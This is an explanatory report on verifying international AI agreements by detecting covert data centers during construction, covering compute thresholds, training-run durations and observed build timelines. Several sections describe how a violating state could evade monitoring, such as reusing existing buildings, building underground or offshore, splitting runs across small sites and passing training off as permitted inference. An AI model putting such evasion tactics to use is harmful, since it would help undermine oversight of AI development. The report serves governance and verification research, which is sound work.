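# Detecting covert AI training through data center construction

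## Why watch construction instead of the training run?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and software agents gets its abilities from a training run, in which specialised chips process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its outputs. The run produces a file of weights. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of the hardware.

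No single chip could finish such a job in a useful time, so developers connect thousands of chips through a fast network into a cluster that works like a single machine. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would compute equally fast. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which cooling towers or large chillers must remove.

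Most proposed international agreements on frontier AI regulate large training runs, although size itself is not the concern. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat computation as a proxy for risk. Ideally, they argue, states would restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe). But researchers do not understand AI safety well enough to define dangerous development precisely, whereas they can count operations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds two practical reasons. Frontier training requires computing power, and the amount it uses has doubled about every six months for a decade. Computing power is also housed in large physical installations, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms.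 Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts the proxy for the near term but expects it to become less reliable, because models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run, and better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation.

An agreement's compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which it bans or regulates a run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four name a figure, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest ban comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who want a coalition led by the United States and China to prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so a faster cluster would violate the agreement regardless of what it computes. The threshold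 matters for detection because it determines how large a facility a violator needs, and small facilities are harder to find.

### Declared sites and covert ones

A party that wants to exceed the threshold can run a prohibited job under a harmless label at a declared data center, which inspectors may have visited. Or it can train at a covert facility, meaning a data center that it had to declare and did not. Wasil and colleagues distinguish these cases as unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets separate goals for accounting for the use of known data centers and for ruling out hidden ones.

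At a declared site, the monitor has to find out what the chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some tools for this: data centers log their chip activity for later audit, a verifier re-runs a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and instruments classify workloads by power draw and network traffic. The operator then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. If doubt persists, the regime can cut the power. Watching for construction adds little here because the building already exists and nobody disputes what it is.

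The argument for watching construction applies only to covert facilities, where the monitor has no logs, no meters and nobody to ask. From above, a data center in the middle of a prohibited training run may look exactly as it would if it were forecasting the weather. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of one another's computations without cooperation. Satellites and intelligence services can, however, show them the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investments in computing and power infrastructure.

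### The argument

One reason to watch construction is that a large training run may take only days or months once the cluster works. When the run ends, the developer has a file that is easy to copy and move elsewhere, so destroying the data center at that point would not destroy the model. Daley concludes that detection after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning."

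Investigations and disputes, however, are slow. A monitor with a suspicious image has to gather more evidence, persuade its own government, confront the other party and obtain access, and the other party can contest every step. Wasil and colleagues point to the challenge inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which allow a visit at short notice when suspicion arises. An AI agreement would have to create such a right first, and states bargain hard over inspections. Daley recalls the talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. This was one of several differences, and the talks never produced a comprehensive ban. The treaty the parties signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed inspectors.

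Construction is also slow, but its slowness helps the monitor. The fastest of the very large AI sites take just over a year from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on satellite and permit data from the research institute Epoch AI. These sites are also conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* identifies cooling infrastructure as a key feature for finding them, because the chillers are massive and the equipment would overheat without them.

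So monitors should look for the data center. If they find it while it is still under construction, the slow process of accusation and inspection can start before any training does.

Watching construction also has a legal advantage. If an agreement requires parties to declare their data centers, an undeclared one is a violation even if it never trains anything, so the monitor does not have to prove from outside what the chips computed, which is nearly impossible. This advantage depends largely on when the agreement requires the declaration. If the duty begins only when a site starts operating, a party caught with a half-built data center can say that it planned to declare it later.

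### The timing condition

The whole argument rests on a comparison of times:

detection lag + response time < duration of the activity being watched

Detection lag is the time between the start of an activity and the moment a monitor recognises it as a likely violation. If an analyst sees the site in an early photograph but mistakes it for a warehouse, the lag continues. Response time is the time needed to confirm the suspicion, dispute it and stop the activity. If the monitor watches a training run, the duration is the length of the run. If it watches a building project, the duration is the length of the construction phase, from the first visible site work until the cluster can run. Warning time is the duration minus the detection lag, so the condition is equivalent to requiring that warning time exceed response time.

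If responding to a training run takes longer than the run itself, a regime that watches only runs will respond too late, even if it detects every run on its first day. This is the best reason to watch a longer activity, such as data center construction. Daley wants the design to include a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences. If states could detect runs and really agree to act within days, watching runs might be enough.

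A longer activity brings no benefit, however, if the detection lag grows along with it. The warning time is only the part of the build that remains after the site is recognised. If a site becomes recognisable only when the cooling equipment goes in, the months of earthworks and steel before that point add nothing to the warning time.

This remainder excludes the training run because the day the cluster can run is the safer deadline. A monitor who misses the end of construction still has until the end of training, but Wasil and colleagues ask for "early" warning, meaning before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorized advantage, and a partly trained model may already be of some use.

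Wasil and colleagues also ask that warning be "reliable". Detection lag varies with the site and with luck, and some sites are never detected, so in practice this condition is met only with some probability. The required probability is a political choice. Daley expects parties to fight over how large an undeclared run the regime must catch, how often, and how quickly, and expects opponents of an agreement to present every imaginable evasion as proof that it cannot work.

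### Who proposes it, and how strongly

Searching for undeclared data centers from above is a standard proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten counted satellite surveillance in six of the eight plans they compared. But the main works on verification treat overhead surveillance as one method among several.

Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing (satellite and aerial imagery) as one of ten verification methods, alongside whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and inspections. They want verification to cover the construction of unauthorized data centers as well as their operation. They also name ways to evade remote sensing, such as building underground or pumping heat into a large body of water, and rely on other methods to fill the gaps. Baker and colleagues give imagery a smaller role. Their system has six layers, ranging from security features in chips to interviews and national intelligence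 work, and satellite images are a less robust supplement to these layers. Harack and colleagues value satellites because using them requires nobody's permission, but they plan on the pessimistic assumption that a violator can spread a run over many small data centers at little cost. A search for large building sites would then miss much of the relevant activity.

Scher and Thiergart are the most sceptical about detecting secret data centers. They would rather track chips through the supply chain, though they would monitor data centers too. They think distributed training will let many sites act as one, and that covert sites may be hard to detect in any case. Chips are closer to the activity that an agreement is meant to control, and they pass through a supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

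The stronger claim, that construction is the main opportunity for detection, has support for one unusual kind of site, the seabed data center. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that monitors are much more likely to catch such a site during construction or maintenance than through the heat or noise of its operation, because few shipyards and cable-laying vessels can do the work. But they expect a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building to leave only a minimal construction signature, so their ranking can't be assumed to hold on land.

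### What has to be true

On land the claim has to rest on four assumptions, and each of them is open to challenge.

Watching construction works only if a violator must build. That assumption fails if the party hid a cluster before the agreement took effect, or if it can put chips into existing buildings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal on AI. It gives an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but the remainder could still be large. In the discussion of *Plan A*, the median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for detection. Those chips would need power and a building, though not necessarily a new one.

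Watching construction works only if data centers take a long time to build. The best public measurements of build times come from Epoch AI, whose dataset covers a subset of the American facilities that commercial companies are building, some larger than a gigawatt. A state might build faster if it were in a hurry, or if the threshold were low enough that it needed a far smaller cluster.

Monitors must be able to recognise the site early in the build. Chillers are installed later, and until then a data center can pass for a warehouse or a factory. Permits and company announcements also help analysts identify open commercial projects, but a covert project would try to avoid leaving such records.

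Discovery must also lead to action, an assumption that has received the least attention. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future work. Daley mentions tighter inspections or a suspension of market access as possible penalties, to be agreed in advance. Without such an agreement, the site could still be completed even if a monitor found it in the first month of construction.

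## How long does a large training run take once the cluster exists?

The time a finished cluster needs to train a model follows from a short formula:

duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about seven hours to complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest level at which any of the main proposals would ban a run. These times assume 40% utilisation, a reasonable round figure for a well-run job. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into training. The chip loses the rest while it waits for data, for other chips or for a repair. An H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at 40% utilisation each chip contributes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

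| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, however the violator divides them. With about 100,000 chips, the run takes seven hours, and no inspector will reach a disputed site in that time. If the violator has only 1,000 chips, it takes 29 days, and a very fast challenge process might just beat it. A smaller cluster therefore makes the building less noticeable but gives others more time to react.

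Real runs tend to be slower than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 89 days, but the formula predicts 67 days for the 16,384 H100s that Meta used. Breakdowns probably explain part of the gap. Teague and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of that run, about one every three hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of only 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and networking. The figures in *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, imply that its older A100 chips ran at roughly a fifth of their top speed. Eight-bit arithmetic, on the other hand, can make the same chips about 1.5 times as fast. With poor engineering, a run might take two or three times as long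 as in the table, so a seven-hour run would take 14 to 21 hours.

### What each threshold requires of a violator

The formula can also be solved for the smallest cluster that can finish a training run by a given date. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, which is about as long as developers have spent on their largest runs.

| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
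|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3–0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3–5 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32–48 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 320–480 MW |

The lower power figures are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption of 1 kilowatt per chip. The higher ones are based on Teague and colleagues' estimate that 100,000 H100s draw 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW including the rest of the servers and the network switches.

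*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would set the ban at 10²⁵, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban runs only above 10²⁷ but would require a licence from 10²⁵ up.

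Breaking the 10²⁷ FLOP ban in three months takes a site of several hundred megawatts, with cooling plant and power lines to match. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a similar estimate from Josh You of Epoch AI, who thinks a run of that size would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. Breaking the 10²⁴ FLOP ban in the same time takes about forty servers with eight chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW. A cluster of that size performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, so a violator can break a ban set well below that level without building anything that stands out from above. Watching construction can therefore help enforce the two highest bans but does little to enforce the lowest.

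Proposals with low thresholds partly make up for this by limiting hardware as well as training runs. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would start, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban would start. A hidden cluster of 320 chips would be twenty times over the hardware limit even if it had never been used. That makes the legal case easy, but it doesn't make the cluster easier to find. They would also cap post-training, the further training of an existing model, at 10²³ FLOP, which 32 chips could exceed in three months.

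The two caps on cluster speed are better suited to a search for buildings, because exceeding either one takes at least 10 MW, whatever the cluster computes and for however long. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is the top speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is that of 100,000. A cap also slows down anyone who obeys it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years even at perfect utilisation.

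### How long developers actually take

Developers have not used bigger clusters to finish sooner. Epoch AI's table of training times contains six models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
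| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Grok 3 used about thirty times as much computation as Mistral Large, but its training run was two weeks shorter. Smaller runs vary much more in length. Seven models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP took from 14 to 180 days. The newest entry in the table is from July 2025, and the leading developers have published little since then about how long their training runs take.

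Commercial developers usually train for three months, but a violator in a hurry need not take that long. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. Under the assumptions above, 100,000 H100s could repeat that run in six days.

A violator could also use fewer chips and train for longer. In a separate analysis of 38 leading language models, Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. In a simple model, a developer must finish by a fixed date. Starting T years before that date gives it T years of computing, but only with the chips and methods available at the start. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, the useful work is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms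 become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, so the best T is 8.6 months.

That limit might not hold under an agreement. If a ban on AI research stopped algorithms from improving, and only chips got better, 1/g would rise to more than three years. A violator with a fixed stock of hidden chips and no way to buy newer ones would gain even less by waiting. Over nine months, it would need only a third of the chips in the second table, or about 1,100 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but there would be six more months in which someone might reveal the run.

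The most recent evidence on the size of runs comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of them set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, backslashN notes that the figure includes post-training and considers it very bad news for agreements that rely on counting computation. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most."

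A three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, which draw 32 to 48 MW, so a developer with Anthropic's methods could train a leading model on a cluster of that size. A ban that starts at 10²⁷ FLOP would allow most 2026 Claude models, with a licence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that even a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. The company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each tenfold cut in the threshold also makes the smallest cluster that can violate it ten times smaller.

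But a state that risks a secret programme presumably wants a model near the frontier rather than one just over the threshold. If such a model still takes close to 10²⁶ FLOP, the violator needs tens of megawatts even when the ban starts at 10²⁴. Monitors cannot count on violators needing that much power for long, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling.

### What a run looks like from outside

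The main outward sign of a training run is its high and almost constant electrical load, whereas most commercial buildings use far less power at night. A monitor with access to the utility's records could look for that pattern, but would also find smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. They conclude that the size of the load alone cannot identify an AI site. Waste heat also cannot show what program the equipment is running, only that it is on and roughly how much of it there is.

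A meter at the site would reveal more. Chips in one training run are synchronized, so power use can dip when they all stop to exchange results, and it drops when a fault halts the job. Llama 3.1's interruptions would have produced a distinctive pattern in the readings. But a monitor would have to find the site before installing a meter there.

Network traffic is similar. Chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, but nearly all of it stays inside the building. The training data can arrive weeks earlier, even on disks, and the result is a single file. A data center that serves a chatbot constantly exchanges traffic with its users, so a large site with little outside traffic is worth investigating, though a laboratory that simulates the climate or designs weapons would also have little. A run spread over several sites is easier to detect this way, because the sites must keep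 sending each other updates.

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, is the permitted work that looks most like training. Scher and colleagues want existing AI services to continue, so their chip monitoring starts by distinguishing inference from training. They expect this to require inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. If inspectors need that much access to tell the two apart, satellite imagery is unlikely to be enough.

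Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of no more than about 20% for this stage, so the same amount of computation also takes longer. If half of a 10²⁶ run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need 72 days for the whole run instead of 29. The monitor would have more time to detect the run, but for most of that time the chips would be doing much the same work as a lawful chatbot service.

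### One run is only part of a programme

A developer rarely gets a good model from a single attempt. Before the final run, it tests ideas at small scale, generates training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of research spending on computation at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for final runs. The pattern probably holds at Anthropic too, since research and development took most of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

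If a covert programme had the same proportions and did everything on one cluster, a final run of 29 days would imply between four and ten months of work there. That is probably too high, because the shares measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so experiments account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending. Still, the cluster would be busy, and its staff would know about it, for much longer than the final run lasts.

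Published accounts of single models leave out most of this work. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours for its released model, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. The training that is reported also has several stages. EngGPT2's developers spent 23 days on pretraining, the first and longest stage, then seven days on a smaller intermediate stage and 20 hours on teaching the model to handle long texts. Post-training took additional time.

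A violator can shorten its programme by copying. Companies behind the frontier can learn which methods work from publications, rumours and the behaviour of rival models, so they can skip many experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu do not draw firm conclusions from three companies. An agreement that halted frontier progress for years would probably help copiers, because more of the methods would leak in that time.

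The experiments also don't have to happen at the secret site. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP, although separate rules would restrict the research itself. A state could do its small tests in the open, pass off larger ones as permitted work at declared data centers, and keep the hidden cluster for the final run. The site would then have to stay secret only during construction and the weeks of that run.

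## How long does a large AI data center take to build?

Construction, commonly estimated at one to two years, usually takes up most of the time a covert site must stay hidden. Sightline Climate, a data company, gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SynMax, which follows projects by satellite, puts the median at about 18 months from land clearing to completion, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. However, a large campus can have chips running more than a year before its last building is finished, and planning often starts years before anyone clears the land.

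### The order of work

The developer first chooses a site, arranges power and applies for permits, which can take longer than construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, write that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center. An anonymous online guide, *Construction & Power Layer*, allows one to three years for environmental review alone. A government building in secret can exempt itself from reviews and public hearings, but it still needs electricity.

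The guide sets a target of 18 months for the rest and divides most of it like this:

| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Site preparation, remaining permits, orders for slow equipment |
| 3–6 | Foundations, underground utilities, groundworks for the substation |
| 6–9 | Steel frame, roof and walls; delivery of major equipment |
| 9–12 | First electrical and mechanical work, chillers, switchgear |
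| 12–15 | Rest of the fit-out, controls, first tests |

Racks (cabinets of servers), networking and final tests come last.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, went up in roughly this order but with a faster start. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024, and the developer, Crusoe, finished the first shell within six months, according to Cleanview. The electrical and cooling work took about seven more months. By late June 2025 the chillers were in place and Oracle had begun to deliver racks of Nvidia chips. The racks, network and tests took about three months, and the building was fully operational by late September.

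Many of these tasks overlap. Developers order transformers and other equipment with long delivery times while still planning the site. At Abilene, the first racks arrived about three months before the interior work was due to finish. On a campus with several buildings, crews also work on different stages at once. When Abilene's first building started running, the third was getting its chillers and the fourth had just received its roof.

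A single building leaves less room for this, because the chips cannot run at full load without power and cooling, and testing takes time even when the structure goes up quickly. Giga Energy, a builder that advertises a construction phase of as little as eight weeks, still sets aside months 8 to 10 of its schedule for commissioning, testing and handover.

### What Epoch AI's dates measure

Epoch AI's timelines have three milestones. The first is the start of construction, marked by visible land clearing or building work. A site is "first operational" at the first sign of an electrical load, or when images or documents indicate a finished building with power and cooling. The last milestone is 1 gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads as well as the computers. Because researchers rarely see a building switch on, Epoch AI assumes by default that a building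 begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if power or cooling equipment is still missing.

The 150-day default looks optimistic for large campuses. Abilene's first building needed at least nine months to go from finished shell to full operation. Its fourth had a roof by late September 2025 but probably began operating only in May 2026. At the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, one building took more than seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The default also affects published build times. Epoch AI dated New Carlisle's first operation to June 2025 because the roofs had been on for over five months, so that date is partly an assumption. Amazon's cloud chief confirmed in October that the chips were running.

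In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the sites it studied would take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt. None had reached that size yet. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second data center in Memphis. Epoch AI also named five sites that would probably pass 1 gigawatt during 2026, so readers can check the forecasts a year later.

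The table below draws on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Meta Prometheus* and on the two site histories above. Those histories give IT power, the capacity that serves the computing equipment itself. For those sites, total power in the table is IT power plus the overhead that Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes by default, which is 20% for Amazon and other very large cloud companies and 40% for most others.

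| Site | Clearing began | First operation | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Clearing to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Feb 2026 | June 2026 | 15 months |
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | Jan 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | July 2026 | Nov 2026 (estimate) | 29 months |
| Meta Prometheus | April 2022 | autumn 2025 | May 2026 | not yet | over 4½ years |

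The fifth site, Microsoft's in Fayetteville, Georgia, was a borderline case due in March 2026. Epoch AI's current database now lists it at 636 MW of IT power, so its total power is less than a gigawatt even with the higher overhead.

All five forecasts were too early, by two to four months for the three sites that reached a gigawatt. Abilene's date is still uncertain. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimated when the last two would be finished from the pace of the earlier ones. The two campuses that started on bare land took a little over two years to reach a gigawatt, whereas Colossus 2 started with an existing building. Meta's campus consists of several separate projects, so the time counted from 2022 is a poor measure of how fast anyone can build.

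Projected dates further ahead deserve more caution. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now puts completion in the second quarter of 2028.

### A training run can start before the campus is finished

For a monitor, the important date is usually when a site first operates. Abilene's first building held about 127,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it could have finished a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 23 days, in October 2025, when the full campus was still more than a year from completion. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would have taken the same building seven and a half months and could have ended in May 2026.

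Colossus 2 would have been faster still. Its first phase had about 278,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the level of the highest proposed bans, in three and a half months. If xAI had used the whole phase for one run of that size from the first day, it could have finished about eleven months after clearing began, more than four months before the site reached a gigawatt.

For a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, the relevant construction phase at Abilene therefore lasted only 16 months, although the whole campus took 29. Measuring until the campus reached a gigawatt would overstate the monitor's warning time by about a year.

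### Fast builds and what their clocks leave out

xAI's first Colossus data center, which opened in Memphis in 2024, is the best-known fast build. On its website, quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company says that it heard estimates of 24 months and did the job in four. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives the time as 122 days and the site's size as 300 MW.

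xAI put the chips in a closed Electrolux factory, so the 122 days include no land clearing, foundations or shell. They also exclude the time it took to find the building and order the chips. And the first cluster was only half as large as the later one. Epoch AI counts 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Still, 100,000 is three times what a violator needs to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in three months. If a suitable building is available, four months is a realistic build time.

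xAI built Colossus 2 nearly as quickly as its predecessor. Bisnow reported that the site reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for large clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, and that it could reach a gigawatt three months later. Epoch AI's images from early September 2025, six months after clearing began, show enough chillers for 200 MW. But the gas turbines meant to power the site were not fully connected, and the first cluster started in October, nearly eight months after clearing began. The site reached a gigawatt eight months after that. xAI had put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

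The choice of starting date can also make an ordinary build look fast. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's satellite images show land clearing in February 2024, and Epoch AI dates the start of operations at the same seven buildings to June 2025, 16 months later. A monitor could have seen the clearing seven months before the reported start of construction.

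Meta tried to save time on the building itself. In 2025 it began putting chips in large weatherproof tents with prefabricated power and cooling modules. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), the design omits backup diesel generators, so Meta accepts a higher risk of outages to build faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) calls one of Meta's tent projects the fastest in its data. The first structures were standing eight weeks after land clearing began in April 2025.

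The tents at Prometheus in Ohio took much longer to start running. According to Baxtel's *Meta*, building permits indicate that work on one row of them began between April and August 2025. They looked structurally complete in May 2026, but the gas plant next door was unfinished. Infrared video first showed four of them running at the end of August, 12 to 16 months after work began, which is about as long as the first conventional building at Abilene took. Six more tents may have to wait until mid-2028 for their power plant, although most of them already had roofs in May 2026. Tents save time on the building's shell, which was already a short part of construction.

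### Late projects and slow projects

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported, based on SynMax's satellite data, that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of delay. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes the most prominent case, a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Plans called for ten buildings and 1.4 gigawatts, with delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots and building work on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule, but construction executives reported a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters.

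According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, clearing at the site began in August 2025, and it still had no working capacity in July 2026. If the first building opens in early 2027, it will have taken about a year and a half, which is a normal build time even though the opening would be later than announced.

Much of the argument about delays has this problem. Axios reports Sightline's finding that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed, and that up to 11 gigawatts due in 2026 showed no signs of construction. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) makes a broader claim in its title. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who sell a rival forecast, object that such counts include speculative announcements as if they were firm plans. Their forecast for the data centers that the largest cloud companies are building for themselves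 changed by only about 1% over six months. Similarly, SynMax's own review of 138 projects due in 2025 found that the median build had become five months faster, at least among projects that broke ground. So the share of late projects reflects developers' promises more than how long construction takes.

Some projects take longer than planned once work starts. A developer in New Jersey planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast walls and prefabricated parts. The shell went up very fast, but late deliveries and a slow electrical and mechanical fit-out stretched the job to 10 or 11 months, by Knuhtsen and colleagues' estimate. An Oracle campus in New Mexico was due to start operating in late 2026, about a year after construction began. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it to get its first power in 2029, because the gas pipeline it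 depends on lacks a route and federal approval.

A government could override the permit dispute in New Mexico, but it would still have to lay the pipeline. The delays in New Jersey came from suppliers and from the work itself, and secrecy would be unlikely to shorten them.

### Chinese build times

The few measured cases do not show the difference in construction speed between the United States and China that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described in December 2025. He said data centers take about three years to build in the United States, while in China "they can build a hospital in a weekend," according to a Fortune headline quoted in Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*.

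The best-documented example is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, the subject of a November 2026 report by Epoch AI's Ben Cottier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates land clearing to October 2023 and the start of operation in the first building to June 2025, 20 months later. That building had 42 MW of IT power and about 19,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in five months. By August 2026, nearly three years after clearing, the campus had 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

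On average, a building at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full capacity. One was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but didn't start operating until May 2026. Slow construction cannot explain all of that delay, and a chip shortage may have contributed. Epoch AI estimates about 18 months (550 days) for a similar building at another Huawei campus, in Wuhu.

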